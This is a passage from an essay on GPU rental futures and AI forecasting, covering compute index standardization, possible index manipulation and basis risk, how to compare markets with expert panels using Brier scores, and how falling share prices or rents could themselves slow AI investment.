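*From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* describes CME and Silicon Data's original plan, which used a common unit equal to one hour of an H100 at a certain numerical precision, with fixed conversion factors for other chips. Conversion is difficult because a chip that is three times as fast on one task may be only twice as fast on another. Even chips of the same kind differ. Transformer's *Will bets on price of compute help or harm AI economy* reports that Silicon Data found differences of up to 38% in the performance of rented Nvidia GPUs.

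In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the CFTC doubts that computing is yet interchangeable, standardized or liquid enough for a normal futures market. It says private deals account for most of the market's value, and asks whether any existing index is reliable enough to settle a contract. A provider could influence an index by changing its posted rates, moving chips to or from a venue the index covers, or delaying deals until after the measurement period. Transformer describes another method, in which a provider reports a high GPU price while secretly giving the customer a discount on storage.

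Compute Desk says its indexes use verified private deals for bulk, reserved capacity, which should make them more representative than posted prices. But according to Transformer, the index that Architect will use relies on independent neoclouds and leaves out the largest AI companies' deals. The index could rise while a particular neocloud's income falls, which traders call basis risk. Forecasters have the same problem, because the futures might correctly predict the index but not what labs pay for most of their computing.

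New futures markets often fail for less technical reasons. Xing lists five conditions for success from a 1986 study: volatile prices, a large underlying market, a standard product, enough people who want protection against price changes, and no good alternative to the contract. CME delisted its pork belly futures in 2011 after 50 years of trading. According to Transformer, they ended because bacon had become a year-round food with steadier prices. GPU rents are volatile enough for now, but the lack of a standard product is the larger obstacle.

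### Markets against expert panels

A forecaster with access to both a market and an expert panel needs to know which to trust more. The new GPU rental futures have no track record yet, so we can't use them to judge this. Traders in future rents reportedly underestimated the rise in 2026, but that is little help in comparing them with experts unless both forecast the same rent on the same day.

Andrews and Farboodi found a link between bond yields and Metaculus forecasts, but it can't show which is more accurate, because bond buyers weren't answering Metaculus's question and general AI, as Metaculus defines it, didn't arrive during the period studied.

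A fair comparison would take the market's and the panel's probabilities for the same event at the same time and score them. A common choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the market gives 70% and the panel gives 50%, the panel scores 0.25 either way, while the market scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

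A few questions aren't enough to show that the market forecasts better. If 70% is always the correct probability, the market will still lose 30% of the comparisons. Its expected lead would reach twice the standard error, the usual threshold for statistical significance, only after about 84 independent questions. Monthly questions about H100 rents would take seven years to reach that number, and questions about neighbouring months wouldn't be independent.

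Until there is such a record, averaging the two seems reasonable. If the panel gives 20% and the market 40% for exactly the same event, averaging the logarithms of their odds gives 29%. Multiplying by a likelihood ratio would be wrong because the market price is already a probability, and traders have probably read the panel's forecast.

### When prices cause what they seem to predict

A fall in share prices can slow AI by making it harder to pay for chips. A neocloud that wants to raise $1 billion has to issue 10 million shares at $100 each, but 25 million at $40, so its existing owners may prefer to build less. Lenders may also charge higher interest, which raises the rent a new chip has to earn. If the neocloud then orders fewer chips, labs will have less computing power a year or two later, and their customers may have to use less AI.

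A fall in rents can start the same process. Transformer describes how neoclouds would earn less and struggle to repay their loans, while the chips securing those loans lost value. Lenders would take losses, the hyperscalers' investments would look harder to justify, and technology shares would fall. Futures could speed this up, because traders who had borrowed to bet on high rents would have to provide more cash as prices fell, and might sell other assets to get it.

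Rama Cont, a professor of mathematical finance at Oxford, told Transformer that the main danger is the debt behind the data centres, whether or not people trade futures. The Bank for International Settlements, which advises central banks, warned in 2026 that disappointing returns on AI could lead to a "protracted investment bust". Brett Harrison, who heads Architect and profits if people trade these futures, argues that they could also help neoclouds borrow, because an agreed price for future rents would let lenders value a neocloud's income and charge it less interest.

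For someone who only wants to predict adoption, it doesn't matter whether a fall in AI share prices reflects investors' expectations of a slowdown or helps to cause one. Suppose AI shares fall only because interest rates have risen, so investors have learned nothing about AI. If the fall leads to cuts in investment that raise the chance of a slowdown from 20% to 30%, the forecaster should still say 30%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 would produce the same change.

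A fall in AI share prices can cause a slowdown by leaving companies with less money for chips. This matters most to forecasters who want to know what investors have discovered about the technology, because the slowdown will seem to confirm that investors had seen a problem with AI when the only problem may have been a lack of money. The fall should therefore count as much weaker evidence about capability than about chip purchases, at least until the missing chips delay new models.

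Feedback also makes old likelihood ratios less reliable. A fall in share prices has little effect on a hyperscaler that buys chips out of its profits, but it can stop a neocloud that depends on new debt from buying them. A ratio from a period when hyperscalers paid for most chips would therefore be too low for a period when neoclouds borrow to buy them. The ratio would also change if governments or wealthy buyers stepped in whenever financing became unavailable.

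High futures prices can lead companies to add supply, which lowers later rents. If futures imply a rent of $9 for the B200 in 2028, companies may build so many data centres that the actual rent is $6. The futures would then look badly wrong, although $9 might have been a good estimate of the rent without the extra building.
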